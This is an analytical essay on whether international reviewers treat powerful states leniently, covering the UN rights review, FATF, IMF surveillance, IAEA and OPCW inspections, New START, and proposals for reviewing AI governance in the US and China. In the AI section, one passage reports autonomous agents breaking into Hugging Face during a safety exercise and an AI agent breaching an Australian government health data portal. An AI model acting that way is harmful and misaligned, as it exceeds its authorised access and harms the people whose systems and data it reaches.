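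The same response also has different effects outside the review. The Council set up a group of experts to investigate Nicaragua in 2022, and their work does not depend on Nicaragua's attendance. For the United States, Human Rights Watch's *US Failure to Undergo UN Rights Review Should Not be Tolerated* (2026) asks for a briefing by the UN's human rights chief in March 2027, which is much less than an expert investigation. Staying away therefore protects the United States from more scrutiny than it does Nicaragua, but this does not prove favouritism, because Nicaragua's abuses may well justify the closer scrutiny.

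### Why an absent state can stop the review

The Council says that a review cannot go ahead without representatives of the country concerned. ISHR's *US skipping mandatory review requires immediate response from UN Human Rights Council* (2026) calls the review mandatory, but the Council cannot compel attendance, and Terman and Voeten describe participation as voluntary. FATF is in a stronger position because a country cannot stay off its lists by refusing to cooperate. FATF has blacklisted North Korea without ever evaluating it.

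The Council could change its practice and let governments make recommendations to an absent state, so that one state's refusal to attend would no longer deprive the others of a hearing. But the review depends on the reviewed state to accept recommendations and carry them out, and a government condemned in its absence may be less willing to return. Israel's return in 2013 supports waiting, though two American absences suggest that waiting works only when a government sees some benefit in coming back.

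American objections to the Council have some basis, since several of its members have poor records and the studies confirm that governments criticise selectively. But selective criticism would have helped the United States as well as hurting it, because its many allies would probably have been gentle. It could also have used its 70 minutes to answer its critics. The review it withdrew from could impose very little on it, because it was free to reject any recommendation it disliked.

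Eric Tistounet, the Council's first secretary, told the Associated Press that "you are in big trouble" when the predominant global power does not even justify its absence. Human Rights Watch fears that other countries will start to treat attendance as optional, though no other state has yet followed the United States in missing its review altogether. According to ISHR, the Council must decide by its March 2027 session when the next cycle of reviews will begin, which leaves little time to reschedule the American review again if the United States does not attend in January.

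## Whether professional inspectors are stricter with strong states than peers are

If governments go easy on powerful partners, salaried officials of an international organisation could do the checking instead, since they have no trade or alliances of their own to protect. So could inspectors from a rival state, who want to find violations. FATF's evaluations allow only a weak comparison between professionals and peers, because the IMF staff who assessed China and the government officials who assessed the United States were examining different laws. The long record of checks on national economies, nuclear material, chemical plants and missiles is more informative.

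### What the IMF told large and small countries before the crisis

Besides lending to governments, the IMF reviews each member's economy, usually every year, in a process it calls surveillance. Staff visit the country, question officials at its finance ministry and central bank, and write a report for the Executive Board, whose directors represent the member governments. Each country's voting power on the Board depends mostly on its financial contribution, and the United States has by far the most votes, about a sixth of the total.

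The Independent Evaluation Office, which examines the IMF's work independently of its management, studied IMF surveillance in the years before the global financial crisis (2004 to 2007). Its report, *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (Lamdany, Wagner and colleagues, 2011), found that IMF staff had largely endorsed American and British policies while the crisis was building in both countries. Staff praised the light regulation of American finance and urged other rich countries to imitate it. Staff first analysed subprime mortgages (home loans to borrowers with poor credit) in their July 2007 report on the United States, more than six months after trouble in that market had surfaced.

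Most economists missed this crisis, so the IMF's failure to foresee it is not evidence of bias by itself. The evidence of unequal treatment comes from comparing countries with similar problems. In a background paper, Wagner (2010) compared Britain, Ireland and Spain, which all had property booms and fast-growing debt and dealt with the same IMF department. Staff gave Spain the strongest warnings. They also warned Ireland about its banks' exposure to an overheated property market and supported tighter rules on risky mortgages there. In Britain, staff worried that falling house prices would hurt consumer spending, but not that they would hurt banks, and apparently did not suggest such rules.

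Size alone cannot explain this order, because Spain's economy is several times larger than Ireland's. Wagner suggests the reason is that IMF experts fully examined Spain's financial sector in 2006 but only updated an earlier examination of Ireland's. Britain also had a follow-up examination that year. The experts noted that subprime lending was growing there and that banks were relying more on borrowing from financial markets, but their conclusions about both were reassuring.

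In 2001 the IMF also began a regular exercise to identify countries at risk of a financial crisis, but it included only emerging markets. The exercise worked well. Using data from September 2007, it rated every emerging market that later asked for an IMF programme as having medium or high vulnerability. Some senior staff and Board directors proposed adding advanced economies in 2003 and 2004, but the IMF did not do so until 2009. Some senior staff told the evaluators that it would have been uncomfortable to inform those governments that their countries would be included.

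When the IMF extended the exercise to rich countries, its staff tested the new version on data available in 2006. The new version identified the United States, Britain and Iceland as at high risk of crisis in 2007. Lamdany and colleagues caution that the designers of the test already knew what had gone wrong. Still, leaving rich countries out of the original exercise was unequal treatment, because it meant they could not get a bad result.

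Staff also seem to have demanded more proof before criticising advanced economies. They praised new financial products as a way to spread risk, even though nobody knew who held the risk. Yet they would not raise possible dangers without data that were hard to obtain. Wagner points out that they warned some emerging markets even when data were missing.

Other cases fit less well with the idea that IMF staff simply deferred to power. Iceland, with about 300,000 people, received one of the most misguided reports. Its banks had grown from about 100 per cent of national income in 2003 to almost 1,000 per cent by the start of the crisis, yet in 2007 staff called the country's prospects "enviable". They were franker with Switzerland, a major financial centre, about the heavy borrowing of its two largest banks. They criticised Germany and Canada, both G7 members, for having less profitable banks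 than other countries. Staff wanted these countries to give up some cautious practices that later helped protect them.

These examples suggest that the staff shared an idea of good policy that came from the United States and Britain, and judged other countries by how closely they followed it. Littrell suspected FATF's assessors of something similar. Reviewers who judge this way give good marks to a country whose methods have become the standard, even if they have no wish to please it.

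### Why IMF staff held back

The evaluators' interviews also provide direct evidence of fear among staff. Those who worked on the United States reported no open pressure to change their findings. But in some other large advanced economies, officials pressed staff to tone down criticism, and one staff member described the final meetings as "really just negotiation sessions on language". Staff felt freer to present hard-hitting analysis to emerging markets and smaller advanced economies.

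Many IMF staff censored themselves even without pressure. They expected management to side with a large member in any dispute, and several senior staff thought that strong dissent could ruin a career. Governments had only rarely asked the IMF to replace the head of a country team, but staff across the organisation knew it had happened. A former senior official told Wagner that candid surveillance of the largest shareholders did not exist, because "you're owned by these governments".

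IMF staff of any nationality therefore depend on powerful member states. They need their managers' support, and their managers need the large shareholders' support for the budget and for new policies. One member of management told Wagner that you have to pick your battles carefully. A government can benefit from this caution without asking for anything, so an outsider reading the final report, or even the drafts, may find no sign of its influence.

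It is less clear how much this fear contributed to the failure. Lamdany and colleagues concluded that political constraints were not a major factor, with the possible exception of self-censorship. Wagner ranked politics last of four causes, behind weak analysis, poor cooperation between departments and bad internal incentives, though she called the ranking subjective. The interviews took place after the crisis, when staff had an incentive to blame their bosses and foreign governments for their own misjudgements. The evaluators tried to correct for this by checking accounts against one another and discarding unusual views that had no other support.

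In both studies, groupthink and excessive respect for the authorities mattered more than politics. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, employed many highly qualified economists and had information about individual banks that IMF staff lacked. The evaluators describe staff as sometimes "in awe of" such institutions, and call this intellectual capture. Intellectual capture is hard to separate from fear, because an economist who expects no reward for contradicting the Federal Reserve has little reason to look for its mistakes. Better job security would reduce only the fear, and strong states will usually have more experts than the organisation reviewing them.

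Large members could also direct surveillance at other countries. In June 2007 the Board adopted a decision that led staff to focus on whether exchange rates were too high or too low. A senior non-Chinese policymaker told Wagner that the "core purpose" of related talks in 2006 and 2007 was to press China to let its currency move more freely. The new decision prevented China's 2007 review from being completed, and its 2008 report did not go to the Board, which did not discuss a review of China until 2009. The dispute also delayed reviews of several other countries, so the delay was not a privilege for China alone. But it left one of the world's most important economies without a completed review for two years as the crisis broke out.

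In an IEO survey, 86 per cent of respondents from large emerging markets said that surveillance served the interests of the largest shareholders. Many had a motive to say so, because they had just received unwelcome advice about their currencies and reserves. The staff interviews make the complaint more credible, because they include people accused of this bias.

### Attempts to make IMF surveillance even-handed

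The IMF's in-depth assessments of financial sectors were all voluntary until September 2010, when its Board made regular assessments compulsory for the 25 most important sectors. The United States had not agreed to one until the global financial crisis was under way. IMF staff no longer have to persuade it to accept an assessment, but they still have to decide how bluntly to write the report.

In February 2016 the Board also agreed to principles for even-handed surveillance and a mechanism for reporting and assessing complaints, according to the IMF (2016). Complaints are a better remedy for harshness than for leniency, because a government that receives a gentle report will not object to it. If the IMF were too lenient with the United States, someone else would have to complain and risk annoying the IMF's largest shareholder.

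The IMF's *High Level Status Report to the IEO Evaluation of Fund's Recurring Issues* listed even-handedness among five weaknesses that evaluators had found repeatedly. In 2024 the IMF Independent Evaluation Office said the 2016 framework had left open "important questions regarding its application". The Bretton Woods Project (2026), a group that monitors the IMF and the World Bank, reported that even-handedness was again a theme of the IMF's surveillance review in April 2026, citing a statement by the chair of the IMF's ministerial committee. The review followed criticism from the United States, the IMF's largest shareholder, according to the Bretton Woods Committee's *Read Our New Backgrounder on IMF Surveillance and the Upcoming Review* (2026). The United States was thus pressing for changes in how the IMF reviews all its members, including the United States.

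Recent IMF reports on the United States and China have been candid. The Atlantic Council's *The IMF's policy advice needs a louder voice* (2026), an article from an American think tank, gives examples from this year's reviews. Staff described the path of American public finances as "a growing global stability risk", projected that government debt would reach 140 per cent of national income by 2031, and called tariffs a negative shock to the economy. They estimated that China's currency was potentially undervalued by 12 to 21 per cent and criticised its "unwarranted industrial policy". Staff who were afraid to criticise either government would be unlikely to write such reports.

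But according to the Atlantic Council, none of these findings appeared in the managing director's speech before the spring meetings, the IMF's main forecast or the ministers' communiqué. It concedes that these documents concern the world economy rather than individual countries. But before 2007, IMF experts also named many of the relevant risks in a specialised report on financial stability, while the organisation's headline messages stayed optimistic. Most officials do not read long staff reports, and many admitted in interviews with the IEO that they read only the summaries of the IMF's main publications.

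Publicity matters especially for the strongest states because the IMF has little other leverage over them. A government that needs a loan must accept the IMF's conditions, but one that doesn't can ignore its advice, as Britain could ignore the OECD's criticism of its bribery law. So even if staff wrote equally strict reports on every state, the consequences would be much heavier for borrowers.

### Nuclear safeguards

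Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that governments are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. They measure material, examine accounts and install seals and cameras, which leaves them less room for politeness than an economist has when writing a report. They treat states unequally because of the treaty they help to enforce.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 divides its members into two classes. The United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China are nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other member must renounce nuclear weapons and, under Article III, accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material in peaceful use. The five have no such duty, but each has voluntarily offered to let the IAEA apply safeguards at some of its facilities.

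This difference affects what the inspectors can conclude. For 2024, the IAEA reported that nuclear material under safeguards in selected facilities in the five states had remained in peaceful use "or had been withdrawn from safeguards as provided for in the agreements", according to Nuclear Engineering International. If one of the five followed the procedure in its agreement and moved plutonium from a safeguarded plant to a military one, the IAEA's conclusion would still be true, whereas Japan would be breaking the treaty if it did the same.

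Even India, Israel and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons and never joined the treaty, received a conclusion that was firmer in one respect, because it made no exception for withdrawals. Their agreements cover only particular items, but the IAEA found that those items had remained in peaceful use.

There is a reasonable case for having two classes, because safeguards are meant to detect a state secretly building its first bomb, and the five already have bombs that the treaty allows them to keep. Full inspections of their civilian plants would take up a great deal of the IAEA's time and reveal little about their arsenals. The main objection during the negotiations was commercial. West Germany and Japan feared that inspections would burden their nuclear industries and expose their secrets while competitors in the nuclear-weapon states were spared. In December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson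 responded by offering to accept safeguards on American nuclear activities, except those with direct national security significance. The voluntary agreements grew out of that offer as a concession to make the unequal rule more acceptable, and they left the inequality in place.

How strictly the IAEA inspects a state does not simply depend on how powerful the state is. Germany and Japan are rich and influential, and the IAEA inspects them fully. Many small states get light treatment because they have almost no nuclear material. By the IAEA's count, 99 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements in June 2025 had a protocol for such cases, which suspends many of the usual procedures. Three non-nuclear-weapon members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had not yet brought the required agreement into force, and the IAEA cannot draw conclusions about such states.

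The strongest exemption nevertheless went to the states with the most military power, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The treaty itself grants this exemption, so it does not depend on whether inspectors are willing to confront powerful states. Stricter or more independent inspectors would not change the result, because they would have no right to demand more access than the five have offered.

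The IAEA has wider access in states that have accepted a further agreement, the additional protocol, and in June 2025 it counted 144 of them, including the five nuclear-weapon states. But the American version lets the United States exclude activities and places with direct significance for national security. The United States kept a similar exception in chemical inspections, even though the treaty did not provide for one.

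### Chemical weapons inspections and American law

The Chemical Weapons Convention has no class of privileged members. It bans all members from developing, producing, stockpiling, transferring or using chemical weapons, and inspections began when it took effect on 29 April 1997, according to *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* in Issues in Science and Technology. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The Congressional Research Service (2001), which advises the US Congress, called the convention's verification system the most extensive and intrusive of any arms control treaty because it covers civilian as well as government facilities.

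On paper, the OPCW's inspection rules are about as strict with great powers as treaty rules can be. Most inspections are routine visits to sites that governments have declared, but a member that suspects another of hiding something can request a challenge inspection of any location in that country. The accused state may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, for instance by covering equipment, but it has no right to refuse the inspection. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop an abusive request only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. An accused state would therefore need 31 votes to block an inspection, whereas a few objections are enough to block action in the Kimberley Process.

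Congress weakened the convention's inspection system for the United States in the law that put the convention into effect, the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*. Under one provision, now in the U.S. Code, the president "may deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States" after determining that the inspection may threaten national security interests. This covers even routine inspections, and the threat only has to be possible. The president alone makes that judgement, and the provision does not require him to give the OPCW his reasons.

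Another condition prohibits the OPCW from sending chemical samples outside the United States for analysis. The convention requires at least two approved laboratories to analyse samples taken away from a site, so that the finding does not depend on a single laboratory. If both must be in the United States, a foreign government that distrusts the United States may also distrust the result. Inspectors can still test samples on site with their own equipment, so this condition is less damaging than the president's power to keep them out.

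The Congressional Research Service (2002) reported that the conditions were meant to protect national security and companies' confidential information. Both concerns are real, since a foreign inspector could learn about unrelated military work and a sample could reveal the composition of a valuable product. But the negotiators had already provided for these concerns by letting the inspected state limit what inspectors see. A power to refuse outright goes much further, and the convention's supporters argued that using it would violate a basic premise of the treaty.

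The bill's supporters had written a version without the conditions, but the Senate Judiciary Committee added them. Supporters hoped to remove them when the House and Senate negotiated a final text, but the two chambers never did, because Congress put the bill unchanged into a huge spending act in October 1998. The exemption therefore came partly from accidents of the budget process and partly from a deliberate wish to avoid inspection.

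Under general treaty law, a state cannot use its own legislation to excuse a breach. If a president refused an inspection that the convention requires, the United States would be in violation even if the statute allowed the refusal. The OPCW's members can take a grave case to the UN Security Council, but the United States has a veto there. A small country could pass an identical law, but it could not block the Security Council's response without help from a permanent member.

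The president's power to refuse a challenge inspection can matter even if no president uses it. A government considering such an inspection in the United States has to expect a refusal, which would leave it with a public quarrel and no evidence. The law also weakens American requests to inspect other countries, since a government that wants to keep inspectors out could copy it. The Congressional Research Service reported that the convention's supporters feared similar laws elsewhere would make the system less effective.

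OPCW inspectors monitored the United States' destruction of its declared chemical weapons, which ended in July 2023. Their years of intrusive work at military sites show that professional inspectors can examine a great power thoroughly when its government wants the result on record. The law matters when inspectors ask to see a place the government would rather not show them.

### Reciprocal inspections under New START

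The United States and Russia had a stronger reason to admit inspectors under New START, a treaty that took effect on 5 February 2011 and limited their long-range nuclear weapons. Each government sent its own experts to inspect the other's bases, rather than relying on an international organisation, and both had the same rights.

The treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. To check this, each could inspect the other up to 18 times a year. Ten of these inspections could be at bases with deployed weapons, where inspectors could confirm the number of warheads. The other eight were for sites with only non-deployed weapons, such as storage and repair facilities.

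At a missile base, the hosts first declared how many warheads each deployed missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile, and the hosts had to let them count its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, so the inspectors got the number they needed and little else.

A small number of such checks can deter cheating if the hosts do not know which missile the inspectors will choose. Suppose, to simplify, that one in ten missiles at every base carries more warheads than its owner declared. A single random check would have a 10 per cent chance of finding a violation. Ten checks would have a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, chance of finding at least one, and two years of checks at ten a year would have about an 88 per cent chance.

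Both governments accepted this because each wanted the same information about the other. A satellite can photograph a missile silo but cannot count the warheads inside the missile. To send inspectors to Russian bases, the United States had to admit Russian inspectors to its own. If either side turned a team away, the other could do the same the following week, without first persuading a council of other governments. The inspectors also had no reason to be lenient, since they worked for the government that would suffer if they missed something.

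Both sides used almost all the inspections the treaty allowed. The US State Department counted 328 by early 2023, all of them carried out before the spring of 2020. The two countries together averaged about 36 a year, which was the treaty's maximum. None of the peer reviews of great powers discussed above gave reviewers such access, year after year, to the places the state most wanted to protect.

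The arrangement also ended more abruptly than the others. The two governments paused inspections in March 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed them. In August 2022 Russia withdrew its sites from inspection, arguing that Western sanctions and travel restrictions kept its inspectors from working in the United States while Americans could still reach Russia. The United States denied that Russian inspectors faced such obstacles, and in January 2023 it declared Russia in violation of the treaty. President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation the next month, citing Western support for Ukraine. The United States responded by withholding its data and cancelling Russian inspectors' visas.

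Each step followed from the same reciprocity that had kept the bases open. Russia justified its refusal by claiming that access was no longer equal, and the United States responded in kind. Retaliation deters only while both sides value what they would lose. Once Russia decided it could do without inspections, the American response completed the loss of information but gave Moscow no new reason to return.

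This kind of strictness is also hard to extend to unequal states. The United States wanted China to join arms control talks, but Beijing refused, saying its arsenal was much smaller. A country with fewer weapons gives away more when it reveals where they are, and a weak state with no comparable arsenal has no access to offer in return.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the United States and Russia used in 2021, so neither country now has a legal duty under it to admit the other's inspectors. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the treaty's numerical limits for another year if the United States did the same. His offer did not include inspections, and without them each side would have to judge the other's warhead numbers largely from its own intelligence.

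## What this implies for AI obligations on the United States and China

A criminal needs only one country with careless banks to get dirty money into the financial system, and can then move it to London or New York. FATF therefore has a practical reason to press small states hard. It says it issues its calls for action "to protect the international financial system".

Advanced AI is different because the most capable models come mainly from companies in two countries. Reviewers who were strict with every government except those of the United States and China would miss most of the developers they were worried about. Harm from these models can also reach countries that have no authority over the developers. In July 2026 nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an AI platform, during a safety exercise. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached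 a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australia could not have prevented that breach by regulating its own AI companies.

### How open-weight models change the argument

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can download a model, remove its safeguards and run it. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) points out that running a model takes far less computing power than creating one. A country with no AI developers of its own can therefore host a dangerous service, much as a small state can host a careless bank.

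The comparison with money laundering works well for the use of AI models, as opposed to their development. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing that use, calls the FATF regime the closest of three analogues. Banks check their customers and report suspicious transactions, and companies that run models for others could do the same. The paper adds that only international coordination limits cross-border evasion. But money usually passes through a bank, whereas people can run a model on their own machines, a limitation that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies.

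The United States and China still need to be reviewed when models are open-weight. Many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and others from American ones. Nobody can recall the copies once a company has published a model, so a safety test is most useful before release, when only the company's own government can reliably require one.

The concentration in two countries may not last, however. Trager and colleagues reproduce a count of significant machine learning systems in 2022 that lists 16 from the United States, eight from Britain and only three from China. Capabilities also spread as training gets cheaper. If developers elsewhere could match the leaders after two years, a regime that spared the United States and China would address each new danger two years late. Small states would then matter more. Some already matter as places to build data centres, because a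 developer that disliked the rules at home could train its models there.

### What exists in December 2026

Several international and national arrangements deal with advanced AI, but none of them has reviewers assess whether a state is doing its job.

| Arrangement | Whom it covers | Binding? | Consequence of falling short |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | No particular state or company | No | None |
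| OECD reporting | Companies that volunteer | No | None beyond publicity |
| US-China dialogue | The two governments | No published obligations | None announced |
| White House Accord | Six American companies | No | None in law |
| EU AI Act | Companies that supply general-purpose models in the EU | Yes | Fines, or removal of the model from the EU market |

The UN General Assembly created the panel and the Dialogue in August 2025. The panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise research on AI's risks and benefits. The Dialogue is a regular meeting where governments and others exchange views. Neither has a mandate to examine a particular country, and both leave out military AI.

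The OECD collects and publishes companies' reports on how they follow a voluntary code of conduct that the G7 agreed in 2023, but it does not grade them. Readers can compare what two companies say about testing, but they learn little about whether the companies' governments would notice if either stopped testing.

President Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI.) The companies agreed to monitor their models, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole process. They did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence'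 safety accord with tech CEOs* notes that the text says these measures could later become law.

*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) reports that the president had also ordered a voluntary scheme in June that lets the government examine frontier models before release. A new interagency body, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities by early February 2027. For now, federal policy on the most capable models relies mainly on companies' consent.

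The European Commission has much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model and require changes. In serious cases it can restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the EU market, and it can fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply to American and Chinese companies but not to the governments behind them.

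Only the US-China dialogue involves both leading states directly. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in May 2026 to start it, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In September they agreed to add a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November that the two sides also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the September announcement did not define which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to share.

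Researchers have begun to grade countries independently. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sorts countries' rules into tiers from S, the highest, down to D. Any policy arrangement specific to AI agents earns Tier B in that category. Tier A also requires rules on permissions or human oversight, along with some regulatory action. A joint statement with another country satisfies one indicator of cross-border cooperation. The researchers relied on public searches, so their grades mostly resemble FATF's technical compliance ratings. No official had to produce case files or answer questions, and a low grade has no consequence.

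An official review would also need an agreed standard, and none exists yet. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that the jurisdictions address much the same subjects but differ in nearly everything else. Of the 17 that define which general-purpose models their rules cover, only the EU and South Korea use a numerical threshold. The study does not cover the United States or China, but adding two rivals is unlikely to make agreement easier when twenty middle powers have not settled on common rules.

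### The proposal to certify countries

Trager and colleagues set out the most detailed plan for reviewing states. They propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries and leave each government to regulate its own companies. It would cover only civilian AI, because they expect arms control to be slower and harder.

Governments would start by agreeing minimum standards. Trager and colleagues suggest, as an example, that each country require licences for models trained with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (the basic calculations of training), for the companies that train them, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. A developer would have to tell its national regulator in advance how it planned to train a model. The developer or a third party would then assess the dangers, and the regulator would control access to the finished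 model.

The IAIO would then examine each country's laws and whether its regulator can enforce them. These two checks correspond to FATF's two kinds of rating, and Trager and colleagues cite FATF's 11 outcomes as a model. A country without enough experts could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies, which would help with the staff shortages that hurt poor countries in FATF evaluations.

A country that failed certification would face trade penalties. Certified countries would ban imports of any product whose supply chain included its AI, and they could also stop exporting AI chips and other inputs to it. In a stronger version of the plan, a country would have to write these bans into its own law to keep its certificate. A government that wanted to spare an ally would then have to break a commitment and risk its own access to other markets, whereas in FATF it need only object to a listing. Members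 would have to act together to stop a penalty, when usually they have to act together to impose one.

Trager and colleagues take this idea partly from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well governments oversee air safety. The US aviation regulator can ban a country's airlines from flying to the United States if it finds that the country falls short of ICAO standards. China and the EU have related rules. But the paper's two examples of countries in difficulty are Egypt, where Britain stopped some flights in 2015, and Kyrgyzstan, which received foreign help to fix a safety problem. Neither could close a market that other countries badly needed, so these cases provide little evidence of how such a system would treat a great power.

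Trager and colleagues also cite FATF's record as a reason for optimism, though they concede that FATF's effect on money laundering is hard to assess. The share of countries complying with its Recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022, but that figure mostly reflects laws rather than results.

The proposal deals more convincingly with secrecy. An inspector who knew enough to judge whether a leading model was safe would probably learn something about how to build one. National regulators would therefore deal with the companies and pass only limited information to the IAIO. But each leading state would then be checking companies it wants to succeed. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who said people would put less trust in an elevator's inspection sign if it said the owner of the house had done the inspection.

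Trade bans might also conflict with the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Trager and colleagues argue that such bans could be lawful, because the rules let governments protect life, health and essential security. A ban might have to pass a test that weighs the importance of its aim, how much it contributes to that aim, how far it restricts trade, and whether a milder measure would work. The rules also forbid arbitrary discrimination. Equal strictness would therefore help protect the bans, because China would have a stronger legal case against one if the IAIO failed it for a gap that it had overlooked in the United States.

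In 2023 Trager and colleagues thought it reasonable to expect the United States and China to develop highly capable regulators. China has since imposed binding rules on public AI services. The US government has chosen voluntary commitments for the most capable models, so it could not easily meet a standard that required licensing, even if American companies tested their products carefully.

### Other proposals for a FATF-like body

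A month before Trager and colleagues published their plan, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) described a range of ways to monitor compliance. In the least intrusive, governments would report on themselves, as they do on climate policy under the Paris Agreement. FATF and ICAO are in the middle, because they examine governments' rules and sometimes how well they are enforced. The most intrusive would let international inspectors into large data centres, as IAEA inspectors enter nuclear plants.

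*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* takes up a suggestion by Heim and colleagues to use FATF as a model for coordinating oversight of computing power. Governments would agree common standards and review one another without first negotiating a treaty. That would save years and avoid a vote in the US Senate, though a government could drop the commitment more easily. The paper also warns that an "IAEA for AI" would depend on the consent of the states it inspected, as the IAEA does.

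Trager, Kreps and Harack write in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a regime could begin with "just a few major players". Others would then join to keep their access to those players' markets. FATF spread in much this way after the G7 founded it. The approach requires the first members to want the standards themselves, because nobody outside the group is strong enough to press them.

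### If China failed a review

If the IAIO existed, with the United States and China as members, and its staff found China's regulator unable to enforce the standards, a governing board would probably have to confirm the finding. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, so China would sit on the board judging its own regulator. They note that consensus decisions tend in practice to give powerful states more influence.

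If the finding stood, certified countries would stop selling AI chips to China. But the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China since October 2022 for its own reasons. Trager and colleagues describe certification as probably necessary for such exports but not sufficient, so China could pass every test and still not get the chips. It would therefore lose little access to chips by failing. Washington would have to offer better access in return for compliance to make the threat effective. According to VOA, Trump has made clear that he does not want to share the American lead with China.

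A ban on imports would hurt China far more. Chinese manufacturers increasingly use AI in design and production, so a rule covering whole supply chains could eventually reach a large share of the country's exports. The ban would also raise prices and cause shortages in the countries that imposed it. China could retaliate by limiting exports of rare earths, which manufacturers elsewhere need. InfoCom reports that the two governments were still working on American concerns about these supplies at their summit in September 2026. They also moved towards lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. A US government that wanted to preserve such a deal would be tempted to ban only Chinese AI services, because few Americans would miss them.

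### If the United States failed

The United States would be even harder to penalise. American companies design most of the advanced AI chips, so a ban on exporting chips to the United States would partly mean refusing to sell American companies the chips they designed. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of these chips, and ASML, a Dutch company, is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing them, so Taiwan and the Netherlands could in principle hold back American AI development. But Taiwan depends on American weapons for its defence, and the Netherlands is a NATO ally. Taiwan might also have no place in the IAIO, because China opposes its membership of international organisations.

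Other governments could close their markets to American AI. European companies rely on American cloud services and software, so much of the harm from an EU ban would fall on Europe itself. China would lose little from a ban, since OpenAI and other leading American developers do not offer their models there. The penalty would then come mainly from America's chief rival, and Washington could dismiss it as politics.

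The United States might also leave. Trager and colleagues warn that under the stronger version of their plan, the departure of a few key markets could start a cascade. Suppose a country sells 40 per cent of its AI products to the United States, 25 per cent to the EU, 15 per cent to China and the rest to countries outside the regime. Meeting the standards is expensive, so its government will do it only if the certificate protects more than half of these sales. The certificate protects 80 per cent with all three markets in the regime, and 65 per cent if China leaves. If the United States leaves, it protects only 40 per cent and the country drops out too, which makes the certificate less valuable to everyone who remains.

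The threat of exclusion would therefore work best against countries that matter least to advanced AI. FATF's warnings have the same weakness, but with AI the consequences for safety would be worse.

### Automatic triggers

Fixed thresholds let outsiders see when members skip a required penalty, but they do not guarantee that serious failures lead to one. The United States stayed far from referral in 2026 despite two low grades.

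An AI review could instead treat a few duties as essential and penalize a country that fails any one of them. For example, governments might need the power to stop the release of an untested model and to require companies to report serious incidents. A country that lacked either power could not make up for it with excellent rules on everything else.

The objection is that political pressure would shift to the grades. China's near miss in 2019 shows how much one rating can matter. If a single grade could close foreign markets to American AI, assessors would face enormous pressure over it. Narrow factual questions, such as whether a law is in force, would leave them less room for leniency. But a government could pass the law and never use it, so assessors would still have to judge enforcement.

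Numerical thresholds for models go out of date as well. The example of 10²⁴ operations is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk. Trager and colleagues say the limit would need adjusting as algorithms improve, since developers learn to get the same results with less computing. If every change needed consensus, a state whose companies had found a way around the limit could block any update, as Russia helped to keep the old definition of conflict diamonds.

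### Taking away the reviewed state's vote

Barring a state from voting on its own penalty seems clearly right, but it may not be enough, because other states can block the penalty. Russia had no say in FATF when its trading partners reportedly blocked its listing. The United States and China each have many dependent governments that could object on their behalf.

Changing what happens when members disagree would help more. An adverse finding could stand unless a large majority voted to overturn it. FATF already gives similar protection to its evaluation reports, though not to its listings. That protection may explain why the 2026 report on the United States was so blunt about company ownership.

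The WTO shows how a powerful state may respond to such a rule. The losing side in a trade dispute cannot block the ruling, because members adopt it unless every one of them, including the winner, agrees to reject it. But appointing judges to the WTO's appeals body required consensus, and the United States blocked new appointments until, in December 2019, the body had too few members to hear cases. The EU, China and others set up a substitute among themselves in 2020, which the United States did not join. A state that cannot block a finding may instead block the appointments, budgets or rule changes that the reviewers depend on. An AI body would need to settle those matters by majority too.

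Governments know this, so the leading AI states might refuse to join a body that gives them so few ways to protect themselves. Trager and colleagues accept that some states may not take part unless they have more influence than others. A workable compromise might give the United States and China a large say in writing the standards but none in judging their own compliance. This would be less fair to other countries, which would have to follow rules written largely in Washington and Beijing, but it would keep the two powers from influencing their own ratings.

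### Reviewing the largest actors more often

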